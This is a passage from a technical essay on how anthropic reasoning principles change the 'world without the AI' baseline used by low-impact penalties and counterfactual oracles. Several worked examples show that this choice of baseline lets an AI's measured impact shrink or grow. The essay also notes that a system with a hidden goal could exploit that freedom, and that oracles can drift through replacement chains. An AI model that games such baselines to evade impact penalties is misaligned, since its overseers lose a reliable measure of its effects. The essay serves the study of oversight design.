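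Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, describes a standard solution, which Clark Glymour discussed in 1980 and Colin Howson in several later papers. You suppose that you don't fully believe a fact you already know, adjust all your other beliefs accordingly, and then ask what the fact would add. Monton considers this the best approach available but warns that the adjusted probabilities are not always clear, especially when you have to suppose that you don't fully believe you exist. It also isn't settled whether you should imagine that you never learned the fact or learned it and forgot it.

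Monton applies this solution to the *fine-tuning argument*, which is the closest precedent for an AI that has to imagine its own absence. Physicists have found that life could not exist if certain constants of nature had slightly different values. Some people infer that God chose the constants, since life would be very unlikely by chance and God would probably want it. As Monton reports, the philosopher Elliott Sober replied that we have to take our own existence into account. Given that we exist, the constants must permit life, whether or not God chose them. The evidence then has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it can't favour either.

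The usual counterexample, from the philosopher John Leslie, is a prisoner who survives a firing squad. Suppose he initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that the marksmen meant to miss, and that marksmen who aim to kill have a one-in-a-million chance of all missing. His survival makes a plot about 10,000 times more probable than an accident. If he took his survival as given from the start, as Sober's reply would seem to require, he would still put the chance of a plot at 1 percent. That is plainly wrong, and Sober agrees that the prisoner should suspect a plot. Sober explains that we have data about firing squads and human behaviour but none about how often universes permit life.

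By that standard, an AI is better placed than a cosmologist. Engineers can measure how often an unstable gas blocks a signal, and economists know a lot about stock exchanges in a world without the AI. But the prisoner has an advantage over the AI because he can remember what he believed before the shots, while the AI may have no earlier beliefs to go back to.

Another of Monton's examples doesn't depend on memory. God tells you that he drew a whole number from 1 to 20 to decide whether to create a universe that permits life, and what colour of ball to put in a box. Numbers 1 to 9 meant no life and a black ball, 10 meant no life and a white ball, 11 to 19 meant life and a white ball, and 20 meant life and a black ball. You know that the universe permits life, so the number was above 10, and there is a 9 in 10 probability that the ball is white. Monton uses this to show that a fact you were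 already sure of, and could not have failed to observe, can still be evidence.

The example also answers the AI's question, though Monton doesn't put it that way. If there had been no life, the number would have been between 1 and 10, and the ball would have had a 1 in 10 chance of being white. You can work this out even though you exist and could not have been there to see it. An AI could do the same if it were given a complete table of chances like God's, which an ur-prior provides.

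Without such a table, the answer depends on what you choose to forget. Monton gives several ways to suppose that you don't know whether the universe permits life. You could keep the laws of physics and forget the values of the constants. You could keep the types and number of particles and forget the laws that govern them, or keep only the density of matter in each region of space. Learning about fine-tuning gives you a new reason to believe in God if you forget just the constants, but not if you forget the laws, because the discovery concerns only universes with our laws. Monton finds no rule of rationality that favours any of these choices.

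He also notices how much people would have to set aside. For example, many Christians believe in God partly because of what the Bible says about Jesus. But if Jesus lived, the universe permits life, so they would have to set aside that reason too.

An AI that tried to forget that it was running would also have to choose what else to forget. Suppose it deletes "I am running" but keeps "this morning my operator asked me to sort her mail and said that the exchange is closing tomorrow". It could still infer from the second belief that it is running. If it deletes the whole conversation, the baseline chance of a closed exchange goes back to 1 percent. If it keeps the news but forgets how the news arrived, the chance stays close to 100 percent. Keeping the news seems better here, since the operator would have known about the closure anyway. But to reach that conclusion, the AI has to judge what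 would have been true without it, which is what it was trying to calculate.

### Histories that nobody could observe

Even if an AI has a sensible ur-prior, someone might suspect that its beliefs about the world are biased, because it can only observe worlds in which it was switched on. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that humans have a similar bias about disasters. No one would be left to find evidence of a past catastrophe that killed everybody, so the geological record would make such events look rarer than they are. Ćirković and his colleagues called the unobservable histories an *anthropic shadow*.

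Thomas argues that the shadow makes no difference, using an example based on theirs. Each period of history has some chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and life survives one eruption in ten. If the chance of an eruption is 1/2, then in histories where life has survived, eruptions happen in only about one period out of 11. On Thomas's view, survivors who see one eruption every 11 periods still shouldn't multiply that rate by 5.5 to estimate the chance of an eruption.

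That correction leaves out the evidence from survival. If the chance of an eruption in each period were 1/2, life would survive one period with probability 0.55 and a hundred periods with probability less than one in a trillion trillion. If the chance were 1/11, life would last a hundred periods about once in 5,000 tries. A long history is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so with enough data survivors should believe the rate they see.

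He supports this by comparing Jack with Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. They know the same history, including that they both exist. Each also knows which of the two they are, but that has no bearing on volcanoes. So if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

Suppose an AI is in Jack's place and one of its engineers is in Jill's. If they share all their information about the wire, the company and the stock exchange, the AI has no reason to disagree with her about any of these just because its existence depended on the signal. It can use the baseline she would have calculated before it was switched on. This is a good reason to think an ur-prior needn't contain anything specific to the AI's point of view.

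Thomas acknowledges a limit to the comparison. The shared evidence leaves exactly two possibilities for who Jack is, whatever the true eruption rate. But if the number of copies of an AI depended on the facts in dispute, learning which copy it was could change its view of those facts, and SSA and SIA would handle that differently. Thomas prefers to trust known chances in ordinary situations without first settling what people should believe when they have no idea who or where they are.

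### Conditional probability without division

The zero-probability argument also assumes that a conditional probability is just a ratio of unconditional probabilities, which Hájek denies. Suppose you roll a die and learn that it landed on an odd number, so you now give "even" a probability of zero. You can still say that the probability of "even" given "even" is 1, but the ratio formula leaves it undefined because it divides by zero.

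In one of Hájek's less trivial cases, a point is chosen at random on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2, even though the equator has no area and the point therefore had zero probability of landing on it. Hájek also cites decision theorists who think that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to their own choices while they are deliberating, although they must judge what would follow from each option.

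Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic idea, and that the ratio formula only constrains it when the denominator is above zero. Karl Popper had already worked out rules for conditional probabilities that are not defined from unconditional ones, which philosophers now call *Popper functions*. Easwaran, in the survey *Conditional Probabilities*, calls Hájek perhaps the most prominent defender of this view but notes that the ratio is still the typical definition.

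If Hájek is right, an AI that is certain it is running can meaningfully ask what the world would be like if it weren't. But the rules of probability don't determine the answer. The AI gives not running a probability of zero, and any baseline multiplied by zero is zero, so every baseline from 0 to 100 percent is consistent with its other beliefs. Logic or symmetry provides the answers in Hájek's clear cases, but neither determines how the Shanghai stock exchange would have closed if the AI weren't running. The early paper on Scientist AI warned that a system with a hidden goal could exploit this freedom to choose a baseline.

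Taking a limit doesn't remove the freedom either. You could get an answer for the equator by shrinking a strip around it, but the answer depends on the strip's shape. Strips of even width give 1/2. Hájek notes that strips that are wider in the west than in the east also shrink to the equator, and they give a higher figure. An AI could also take different limits to reach its own absence. It could imagine running for an hour, then a minute, then a second, which leads towards a world where engineers are investigating a machine that stopped as soon as it started. Or it could imagine a later and later launch date, which leads towards a world where the company has given up on the project.

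### Setting the switch to off

A causal calculation never needs the probability of ¬*X*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described how to answer a question about what would have happened in three steps:

1. Use all the evidence to infer the background facts.
2. Set the event in question to the imagined value, without changing your beliefs about what came before it.
3. Predict what follows.

An invented example shows how much this can change the baseline. Nine laboratories in ten have careful engineers, whose switch-on signal fails once in a million tries. The rest have careless engineers, whose signal fails 11 times in a million. The chance of a fire within a year is 2 percent at a careful laboratory and 20 percent at a careless one. The AI is harmless and has no effect on fires.

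If the baseline uses ordinary conditional probability, a failed signal is evidence of carelessness. Out of every million cases, 0.9 involve a failed signal and careful engineers, and 1.1 involve a failed signal and careless ones, so the imagined laboratory has a 55 percent chance of being careless. Its chance of a fire is 11.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent in the actual world, where the signal got through. The AI's measured impact is therefore 0.081, and with *μ* at 10 it loses 0.81 points because its engineers are probably careful. An AI that raised the risk of fire from 3.8 to 11.9 percent would match the baseline and lose no points.

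Pearl's steps avoid both mistakes. The AI infers from the working signal that there is about a 10 percent chance its engineers are careless. It then sets the signal to "blocked" and keeps that 10 percent. The imagined laboratory has the same 3.8 percent chance of a fire as the actual one, so the harmless AI receives no penalty and the dangerous one receives a penalty of 0.81. This is the causal supposition that Armstrong and Levinstein set aside for simplicity. It is the most attractive way around the problem for an AI that keeps learning, because it uses everything the AI knows.

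To reason about a world in which it was not switched on, the AI needs a causal model, and errors in that model can make its answer wrong. The AI must know that carelessness causes failed signals and not the reverse. If the engineers became careless because they trusted the AI to catch their errors, their carelessness is an effect of switching it on, and the AI should not carry it over into the imagined world. Data alone is often not enough to determine which way the causation runs.

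Pearl's first step also reintroduces the AI's existence as evidence. The calculation is always defined, but two AIs that draw different conclusions about their makers from the fact that they exist will start from different background assumptions.

### When the assumption meets the evidence

Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid example shows how an assumption of absence can fail in practice. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply a coordinate for a laser meant to hit an asteroid. Alice cares only about what happens if Bob is off. In that case the laser will miss without his coordinate, so giving the correct value for hers has little impact, and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. The laser hits the asteroid even though each AI expects to have almost no effect. This can happen even if Alice is nearly certain that Bob is on, as long as she leaves some chance that he isn't.

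Armstrong and Levinstein then imagine the AIs as robots that can move around. Alice sees Bob working but still has to act as if he were off, so she looks for elaborate explanations of what she sees. Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour to become undefined, and doubt that either robot would keep aiming the laser safely. Although this is a thought experiment, the difficulty follows directly from the set-up. An AI that must assume its own absence faces the same difficulty from its first moment, because it already has evidence against the assumption.

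Alice could rely on the beliefs she had before she saw Bob. That would make her assumption consistent again, but she might then plan a path through the spot where he is standing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that she could instead assume Bob is off, work out general ideas of low impact, and hand them to a new system that is allowed to know he is on. But "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" also counts as low impact under that assumption. People can see that this rule is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude all such rules.

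Language models raise a different form of the problem. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a powerful language model as a predictor of the text and images the world would produce. They want to use it to predict the work of human researchers but worry that it might predict the output of a dangerous AI instead. So they consider conditions that make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. They also consider asking only about the past, when such an AI was less likely to exist.

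The model treats a prompt, such as a news report, as evidence and infers what kind of world would have produced it, so the user can't establish a fact just by stating it. The model's inferences cover the past as well as the future. News that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure is there today. If a model with data up to 2022 is given a report of a nuclear war in 2020, it might infer a different past, as the user intended, but it might also infer that the text is fiction or that a superintelligent AI has tampered with the records.

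In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues add that a model that updates on its own existence might make every imagined past lead to its creation. Suppose the user wants a world with little AI, and so describes an earthquake that destroyed the main chip factories in 2015. The model would ordinarily give the industry a 10 percent chance of recovering within five years and a 90 percent chance of taking twenty. But if only a quick recovery would have allowed anyone to build the model by now, and the model conditions on its existence, the chance of a quick recovery rises to 100 percent. The model then predicts a world in which AI was barely delayed.

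Hubinger and colleagues raise this as a possibility but don't test it. It could result from ordinary conditioning if the model includes the fact that it is running, even if it has no wish to exist. Pearl's steps would prevent it, because the model would set the earthquake in 2015 and predict forwards without requiring any particular outcome. But users can't directly ask for that if the system accepts only evidence.

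## How rival principles about one's own existence change the baseline

Even if an AI follows Pearl's steps, what it infers about its makers from the fact that it is running depends on how it reasons about its own existence.

### One instance or a thousand

In the following example, which we have invented, an AI does not know who made it. Its ur-prior gives a 99 percent chance to background B1, in which its maker is a small laboratory that would run one instance of it. The other 1 percent goes to background B2, in which its maker is a large company that would run 1,000. Event F is a blackout in the maker's town next winter. If nobody ever runs the AI, F has a probability of 0.1 under B1 and 0.9 under B2, because the company would fill its machines with other work and overload the local grid anyway. The baseline for F is the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each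 background:

baseline = P(B1) × 0.1 + P(B2) × 0.9

With the ur-prior, that is 0.99 × 0.1 plus 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.108.

If the AI also takes account of the fact that it is running, it may have to change the probabilities of B1 and B2. Each principle gives every possible world *w* a weight, and a world's new probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Let P(*w*) be the prior probability of *w*, *n* the number of observers in *w* who share your evidence, and *N* the number of observers in *w* who belong to your reference class. The weights are:

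- SIA: P(*w*) × *n*
- SSA: P(*w*) × *n*/*N*
- FNC: P(*w*) × the probability that *w* contains at least one observer with exactly your evidence

FNC stands for *Full Non-Indexical Conditioning*, which the statistician Radford Neal proposed. Indexical words are words such as "I", "here" and "now". Under FNC, you condition on the fact that someone has your memories, in every detail, but not on the fact that this someone is you (Neal 2006, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*).

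Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) states SIA slightly differently, as a boost in proportion to *N* that people then combine with SSA. The result is the same, since *N* times *n*/*N* is *n*. As Neal points out, the reference class cancels when you accept both principles.

The table shows how each principle changes the baseline. In the last row, each instance has a one-in-a-million chance of having exactly this AI's evidence, and the weights are in millionths.

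| Principle | Weight of B1 | Weight of B2 | New P(B2) | Baseline for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ur-prior, no adjustment | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| SIA | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.910 | 0.828 |
| SSA, AI instances only | 0.99 × 1/1 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 1,000/1,000 = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| SSA, AI instances and 1,000 humans | 0.99 × 1/1,001 = 0.00099 | 0.01 × 1,000/2,000 = 0.005 | 0.835 | 0.768 |
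| FNC, identical evidence | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| FNC, distinctive evidence | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 (approx.) | 0.910 | 0.828 |

Depending on the principle, the chance of a blackout in a world without the AI is either about one in nine or more than three in four, even though nobody has learned anything about the grid.

### Who belongs in the reference class

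If the reference class contains only instances of the AI, then the AI was bound to be one of them whoever made it, so under SSA its existence favors neither B1 nor B2. If the class also includes 1,000 humans, instances of the AI are one in 1,001 observers under B1 but half under B2. The AI is therefore about 500 times more likely to find that it is an AI under B2 than under B1.

Neal shows the same effect in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose a Prince sleeps in the same room as Beauty, and the researchers wake him on both days however the coin lands. If Beauty's reference class contains only her own wakings, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she adds the Prince's wakings, the probability becomes 2/5. If she adds everybody else's wakings too, it comes very close to 1/3, the answer under SIA.

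Neal objects that the choice of a reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything, and so should not affect beliefs about matters of fact. The objection seems even stronger for an AI. Whether people count as an AI's fellow observers does not affect the power supply, but it changes the calculated probability of a blackout from 0.108 to 0.768.

Brewer and colleagues think they can remove this dependence. In their framework, *Full Indexical Conditioning*, the weight that a reasoner called Alice gives a world is its prior probability, times the probability that someone with exactly Alice's memories exists (the FNC term), times the probability of selecting Alice from the reference class if she exists (the SSA term). To explain the selection, they imagine a professor who writes a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories, but who cannot predict which of the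 *N* observers will use it.

In one of their examples, Alice was born in Wales but has no idea how many people live there or in the United States. The chance that someone exactly like her exists is proportional to the Welsh population, and the chance of selecting her is one divided by the two countries' combined population. The product is proportional to Wales's share of that combined population. If Alice started out thinking every share equally likely, her confidence that Wales is the bigger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

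Brewer and colleagues claim that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. If Alice selects herself from the whole world, her evidence still favours a high Welsh share of the United Kingdom, but it also favours a high British share of the world. They support the claim with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory to a later paper.

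That reasoning works for shares of a population, but B1 and B2 differ in the number of instances. When evidence is distinctive, Full Indexical Conditioning gives the same baselines as SSA, which are 0.108 with AI instances only and 0.768 with 1,000 humans added. The baseline rises to 0.821 with 10,000 humans and 0.828 with eight billion. It therefore stabilizes as the class grows, as Brewer and colleagues would expect, but at SIA's figure. They added the selection term to avoid the preference for large populations that SIA and FNC share. In this example, a class large enough to make the answer stable also removes nearly all of that term's effect.

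### Copies with the same evidence

FNC needs no reference class, but its answer depends on how distinctive the AI's evidence is. Neal argues that this makes no difference for people. Beauty's two wakings always differ in some detail, since a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and he thinks it arguably impossible in principle for them to feel exactly the same. Any precise experience has twice as many chances to occur if she wakes twice instead of once, so FNC agrees with SIA.

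A company can easily send the same text to 1,000 instances of a model, so that every instance has the same evidence. Someone with that evidence certainly exists under both backgrounds, so FNC leaves the baseline at 0.108. The baseline varies smoothly between the two extremes in the table. It is 0.173 if each instance has a one-in-ten chance of having exactly your evidence, 0.502 if the chance is one in a hundred, and 0.792 if it is one in a thousand.

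If an engineer adds a random six-digit code to each instance's instructions, the baseline under FNC rises from 0.108 to 0.828 once an instance has read its code, even though the code has no connection with the maker or the grid. Neal recommends conditioning on everything you know because irrelevant information will not change the result, but in this case it does. Neal limits the argument to universes too small to contain exact duplicates of an observer, where the problem doesn't arise, but a data centre full of copies falls outside that limit.

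### When the choice of principle matters

Under any of these principles, a harmless AI has a measured impact of zero if it uses the same beliefs about its maker when it compares the world with and without itself. Under SIA, for example, it gives a blackout a probability of 0.828 in both cases.

The choice matters when the AI does have an effect. If a plan would make the blackout certain, an AI that uses the ur-prior measures an impact of 0.892, whereas an AI that uses SIA measures only 0.172, because it thinks there would probably have been a blackout anyway. If the penalty multiplier *μ* is 1 and the plan improves the task score by 0.5, the first AI rejects the plan and the second carries it out. For a plan that would make the blackout impossible, the impacts are 0.108 and 0.828, so the AI that uses SIA gets the larger penalty.

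A counterfactual oracle can have the same difficulty, even though its absence condition is that nobody reads its answer. Its maker and the grid still exist if the answer goes unread, so its forecast of the blackout depends on what it infers about its maker.

The principles disagree only about what the AI should infer about the background facts from "I am running." If the AI takes its background facts from the ur-prior, it doesn't make that inference, and the baseline is 0.108 under every principle. The principles also agree if the number of instances has no bearing on the event. For example, they all give 0.108 if the laboratory would also run 1,000 instances, and 0.1 if the chance of a blackout is 0.1 whoever the maker is.

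Strong evidence of other kinds makes the disagreement small. Suppose the AI reads documents that are 10,000 times more likely to exist if its maker is the laboratory. The baseline under SIA then falls to 0.1008, while the ur-prior updated on the same documents gives almost exactly 0.1.

SIA and SSA also agree if all the possible makers really exist. Suppose there are 99 small laboratories with one instance each and one company with 1,000. An instance that does not know its maker should think there is a 1,000 in 1,099 chance, or about 0.91, that it is the company. SIA already gave this figure, and SSA now gives it too. *Anthropic Bias* makes the corresponding point that if you know many small and many large civilisations exist, the reference class has to include all their members. So designers need to know what the 99 percent in the ur-prior stands for. If it describes a population of real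 laboratories, 0.828 follows from ordinary statistics. SIA and SSA disagree when only one maker exists and nobody knows which kind it is.

### The case for SIA

Neal offers a version of Sleeping Beauty without drugs or memory loss. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child. He tosses a coin and decides to have one child if it lands heads and two, one with each woman, if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the mother will be the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has not read. You are his child, and you don't know which port comes first or whether you have a half-sibling. If the coin landed heads, there was only an even chance that your mother would have his child, but if it landed tails, she was certain to. You should therefore give heads a probability of 1/3. Your mother, who existed all along, should give the same answer, which makes it hard to dismiss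 the reasoning as a trick about one's own existence.

Adelstein's *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) argues for SIA by examining what follows from rejecting it. In one case, taken from Bostrom, Adam and Eve know that they are the first two people and that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under SSA, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for Adam to be one of the first two people if billions followed, so he can confidently expect a deer to appear.

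Bostrom accepts that Adam's reasoning is justified, and says that any probabilistic method will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein replies that Adam has no good reason to be confident about the deer, whether or not he turns out to be wrong.

An AI could easily be in Adam's position. Suppose the first instance of a new model knows that it is the first, and that its company will start a million more at midnight unless an electrical fault stops the launch. The chance of a fault is one in a thousand. Under SSA with only AI instances in the reference class, the fault has a weight of 0.001 and a successful launch 0.999 divided by 1,000,001, so the AI should be 99.9 percent sure that there will be a fault. Under SIA, the chance stays at one in a thousand, because exactly one observer is in the AI's situation either way.

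A supporter of SSA could avoid this result by including eight billion humans in the reference class, because a million extra instances would then hardly change its size. But in the blackout example, the same choice changes the baseline to 0.828. SSA with a very wide class therefore gives nearly the same answers as SIA about how many copies of an AI someone runs.

The instance number also matters in the blackout example. If the AI learns that it is instance number 1, which runs under both backgrounds, SIA returns the baseline to 0.108. SSA with only AI instances lowers it to 0.100, because the AI becomes almost certain that the company isn't its maker.

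### The presumptuous philosopher

A problem with SIA is that it can make you very sure of things you haven't investigated. Bostrom imagines a version of the room experiment in which a spin of a huge wheel replaces the coin. The machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a million people, and otherwise it creates just one. Under SIA, if you find yourself in a room, you should be 99.9 percent sure that the rare result came up. Yet, as Bostrom notes, nothing you can see would be surprising if you were the only person. Likewise, nothing the AI in our example knows counts against its being the one instance in a small laboratory.

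Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story about a *presumptuous philosopher*. In 2100, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, given SIA, our own existence already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

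Ken Olum, who defends SIA, accepts this conclusion but suggests that the two theories might not have started out equally plausible. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you refuse, and you still refuse if he promises ten million. So you must think bigger promises are less likely to be true, and perhaps bigger universes are less likely too.

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that scientists prefer simple theories, which isn't the same as preferring small universes. They also describe a second case in which both theories agree about the size of the universe, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers in it. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand that the crowded theory is true, and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. Such experiments mislead only one time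 in a million, which lowers the philosopher's odds on the crowded theory to a million to one, so the philosopher happily takes the same bet again.

Neal thinks SIA may well be right in that second kind of case. Neal's example is a real theory that Earth-like planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose this zone is a tenth of the galaxy, and the theory looks as plausible as a rival on which such planets form everywhere. SIA makes the restrictive theory ten times less likely than its rival, because the restrictive theory implies fewer observers. If astronomers then find that the Sun is in the zone, which was ten times more likely on the restrictive theory, the two theories are equally likely again. Neal thinks no clear conclusion follows when the theories disagree about the size of the whole universe.

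Adelstein defends SIA by arguing that nobody should be certain of it, so a sensible supporter would still pay attention to the experiment. Adelstein adds that SSA leads to presumptuous philosophers too. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all of them much like us. Under SSA, it would be very surprising that we were born so late, so a philosopher could tell the archaeologists that their data must be wrong.

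Neal concedes that Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) leads to the same preference for more observers as the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), as long as exact duplicates are unlikely. Brewer and colleagues show how strong this preference can be. They imagine a prisoner who has never left her cell and who begins with a prior spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under FNC, she becomes 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Under Full Indexical Conditioning, with conscious observers as the reference class, she can conclude only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer.

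The extra confidence is a practical problem because it can make an AI very hard to correct about its own circumstances. SIA multiplies the odds of B2 by 1,000, and good documents about the maker can outweigh that. But if the company would run a billion instances, the AI starts out believing, at odds of about ten million to one, that the company made it. If its operators then show it records identifying them as a small laboratory, and such records would be forged only once in a million times, the AI should still think the records ten times more likely to be forged than genuine.

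SSA with a narrow reference class has the opposite fault, since it can make an AI confident that a launch will fail. An AI avoids both mistakes if it leaves its own existence out of its evidence about the background facts. In oversight, this is a stronger reason for using an ur-prior than any argument for one principle over another.

### An overseer and an AI who know the same facts

A human Evaluator in the blackout example has no reason to weight the backgrounds by the number of AI instances, so she gives B2 a probability of 0.01, and her baseline is 0.108. If the AI uses SIA, its baseline is 0.828. She and the AI may have read the same documents, so it seems one of them must be mistaken.

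*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which two people assign different probabilities to the same coin toss, and argues that both could be reasoning correctly. Freya and Wigner are asleep in a laboratory when someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine replaces Freya with *M* copies of herself, but there is still only one Wigner. If it lands tails, nothing happens. They wake up unable to tell whether Freya has copies. Wigner gives tails a probability of 1/2, while Freya gives it 1/(*M* + 1). With 1,000 copies, she is 99.9 percent sure of heads.

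Jones and Müller argue for Freya's answer by first imagining a great many identical laboratories. About half the coins land heads, so for every Freya in a tails laboratory there are about *M* Freyas in heads laboratories. They then apply Elga's principle of indifference, which says you should think yourself equally likely to be any of the people who share your situation. The probability of tails is therefore 1/(*M* + 1). Next, someone tells each Freya the number of her laboratory before the coin toss. Jones and Müller assume that this should not change her expectations. Since the other laboratories have no influence on hers, she should give the same answer if hers is the only one. In general, she weights each outcome by its probability times the number of copies, which is the rule for SIA.

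They prove that these two assumptions conflict with a third, which is that you can be nearly sure of something if you are certain that someone with the same theory and knowledge as you is nearly sure of it. Wigner knows everything Freya knows about the experiment, and he knows that she is nearly sure of heads, but his own probability for heads stays at 1/2. Jones and Müller suggest that the two are answering different questions. Each is asking "Will I find myself in a world where the coin landed heads?", but "I" refers to a different person in each case. On this view, no single probability distribution covers what both of them will observe. In *Thinking twice inside the box*, a talk on the same work, Müller concludes that we need an approach that predicts separately what each agent should expect to experience next.

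A supporter of SSA can reject the inference from many laboratories to one. When there are many laboratories, the reference class includes the other Freyas, whose number hardly depends on any single coin. When there is only one and the class contains only Freya's copies, SSA gives 1/2, and Freya agrees with Wigner.

But SSA leads to disagreements too. In an example from *Anthropic Bias*, a fair coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails, and a bookie exists either way. If everyone is in the reference class, the bookie should give heads a probability of 2/13 and the others should give it 20/31. Bostrom does not find this paradoxical, because the bookie knows "I am the bookie" and the others know something different about themselves. He also shows that, in a wide range of such cases, no bet exists that both sides would expect to profit from.

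Neal is less tolerant of disagreement, and thinks you should doubt your reasoning if an intelligent friend has all your information and still disagrees with you. In the version of Sleeping Beauty with a Prince, the Prince starts with a 1/2 probability of heads but changes it to 1/3 when he sees that Beauty is awake too, because he was more likely to find her awake if the coin landed tails. If Beauty agrees that he is right, she can hardly insist on 1/2 herself.

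The same test works for the AI and its Evaluator, but the result depends on how they meet. Suppose her job is to visit one running instance, whoever the maker is. Meeting an instance then gives her no evidence about the maker, so her baseline stays at 0.108. The AI learns that it is the instance she is visiting. Because exactly one instance is visited under either background, SIA gives the AI a baseline of 0.108 as well. Suppose instead that she picks one of 1,000 machines at random and finds the AI running on it. She had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it under B1 and was certain to find it under B2. Her probability for B2 rises to 0.91 and her baseline to 0.828, the baseline the AI already had.

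Under SIA, the Evaluator and the AI can disagree before they meet, but not after they have met and discussed how the meeting came about. Under SSA, they may still disagree afterward. If the Evaluator always visits one instance and the AI's reference class contains only AI instances, the AI's baseline falls to 0.100 when it learns that it is the instance she visits, while hers stays at 0.108. They agree only if they share a reference class. If that class consists of the AI instances and 1,000 humans, including her, both arrive at 0.104.

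Nobody should subtract one party's figure from the other's until the two have compared notes in this way. Suppose the Evaluator estimates the chance of a blackout with a harmless AI running, and the AI supplies the baseline. If she reports 0.108 and the AI reports 0.828, the difference of 0.72 counts as impact. With *μ* at 10, the AI loses 7.2 points even though it has done nothing.

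## Which systems have to be absent

In the condition "the AI never ran", "the AI" could mean one running program, every copy of that program, every system that reasons the same way, or every system that makes predictions. These readings can give very different baselines, even if the Evaluator conditions correctly and takes its background facts from an ur-prior.

### One copy or all of them

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 copies of a spam filter, and any 500 of them send enough traffic to bring down the internet. If one copy had never run, the other 999 would still have brought it down, so each copy measures its own impact as zero if it imagines only itself absent. If it imagines all 1,000 absent, it measures an impact of 0.97, the figure for a shutdown in the earlier stock exchange example.

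Removing every copy may still not be enough, because the customers might have bought a different product that did the same damage. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they would have installed a rival's filter that also shut down the internet. The baseline chance that the stock exchange closes is then 0.9 × 98 percent + 0.1 × 1 percent, or 88.3 percent. The company's filters raise it to 98 percent, so their measured impact is only 0.097. With *μ* at 10, the penalty falls from 9.7 to 0.97.

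### The replacement regress

Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem with oracles. Suppose an oracle predicts what would happen if it did not exist. The question it received is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so it predicts that they would build a replacement and ask that instead. If the replacement works the same way, it predicts that if it did not exist, people would build a third oracle, and so on. The answers pass back up the chain until they reach one that would still be right after people had read it.

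The toy company shows how far this can move the answer. If people would build one replacement and then give up, the replacement answers 6, people read that, and the original oracle answers 7.8. As with a network that learns from its published forecasts, each further step closes 40 percent of the remaining gap to 10.5. With *n* replacements the oracle answers

10.5 − 4.5 × 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 10.15 for five replacements and 10.47 for ten. Designers who imagined the oracle absent in order to get an answer of 6 would instead get almost exactly the self-consistent forecast of 10.5.

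The same chain could harm Heitzig's startup founder. If her chance of success is 40 percent without a forecast, the oracles' answers fall towards 10 percent, even though each oracle's only goal is accuracy.

People might not bother to replace a missing oracle. Let *q* be the chance that they do, and suppose that they would be just as likely to replace the replacement. The oracle's answer *x* then satisfies

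*x* = (1 − *q*) × 6 + *q* × (4.2 + 0.6*x*)

The answer is about 7.3 if *q* is 50 percent and about 9.5 if *q* is 90 percent. The baseline therefore depends on how much people want a forecast, which is unrelated to the company's business.

### Second questions and second laboratories

An oracle that imagines its answer unread, rather than itself absent, avoids the regress only if people don't look for an answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure. They write *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> for the events that erase the first and second oracles' answers. The users want to know E(*F*|*E*<sub>1</sub>,*E*<sub>2</sub>), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is rewarded for predicting E(*F*|*E*<sub>1</sub>), which includes cases where people read the second answer.

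Suppose each oracle's answer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being erased, and the operators consult the second oracle only if they lose the first answer. The second oracle answers 6. The first predicts that, if its own answer is erased, people will read that 6 in 99 cases out of 100, so it answers 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. If the operators instead kept consulting new oracles until they got an answer, they would always end up reading a forecast. Accurate oracles would all answer 10.5, and more frequent erasures would make no difference.

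Operators could easily break the rule without meaning to. Rubi and Johannes expect them to rephrase important questions and ask again. Answers to different questions can also reveal the same information, as a forecast of a company's tax bill reveals something about its profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheme lets operators put *m* questions under a single erasure event, with the reward

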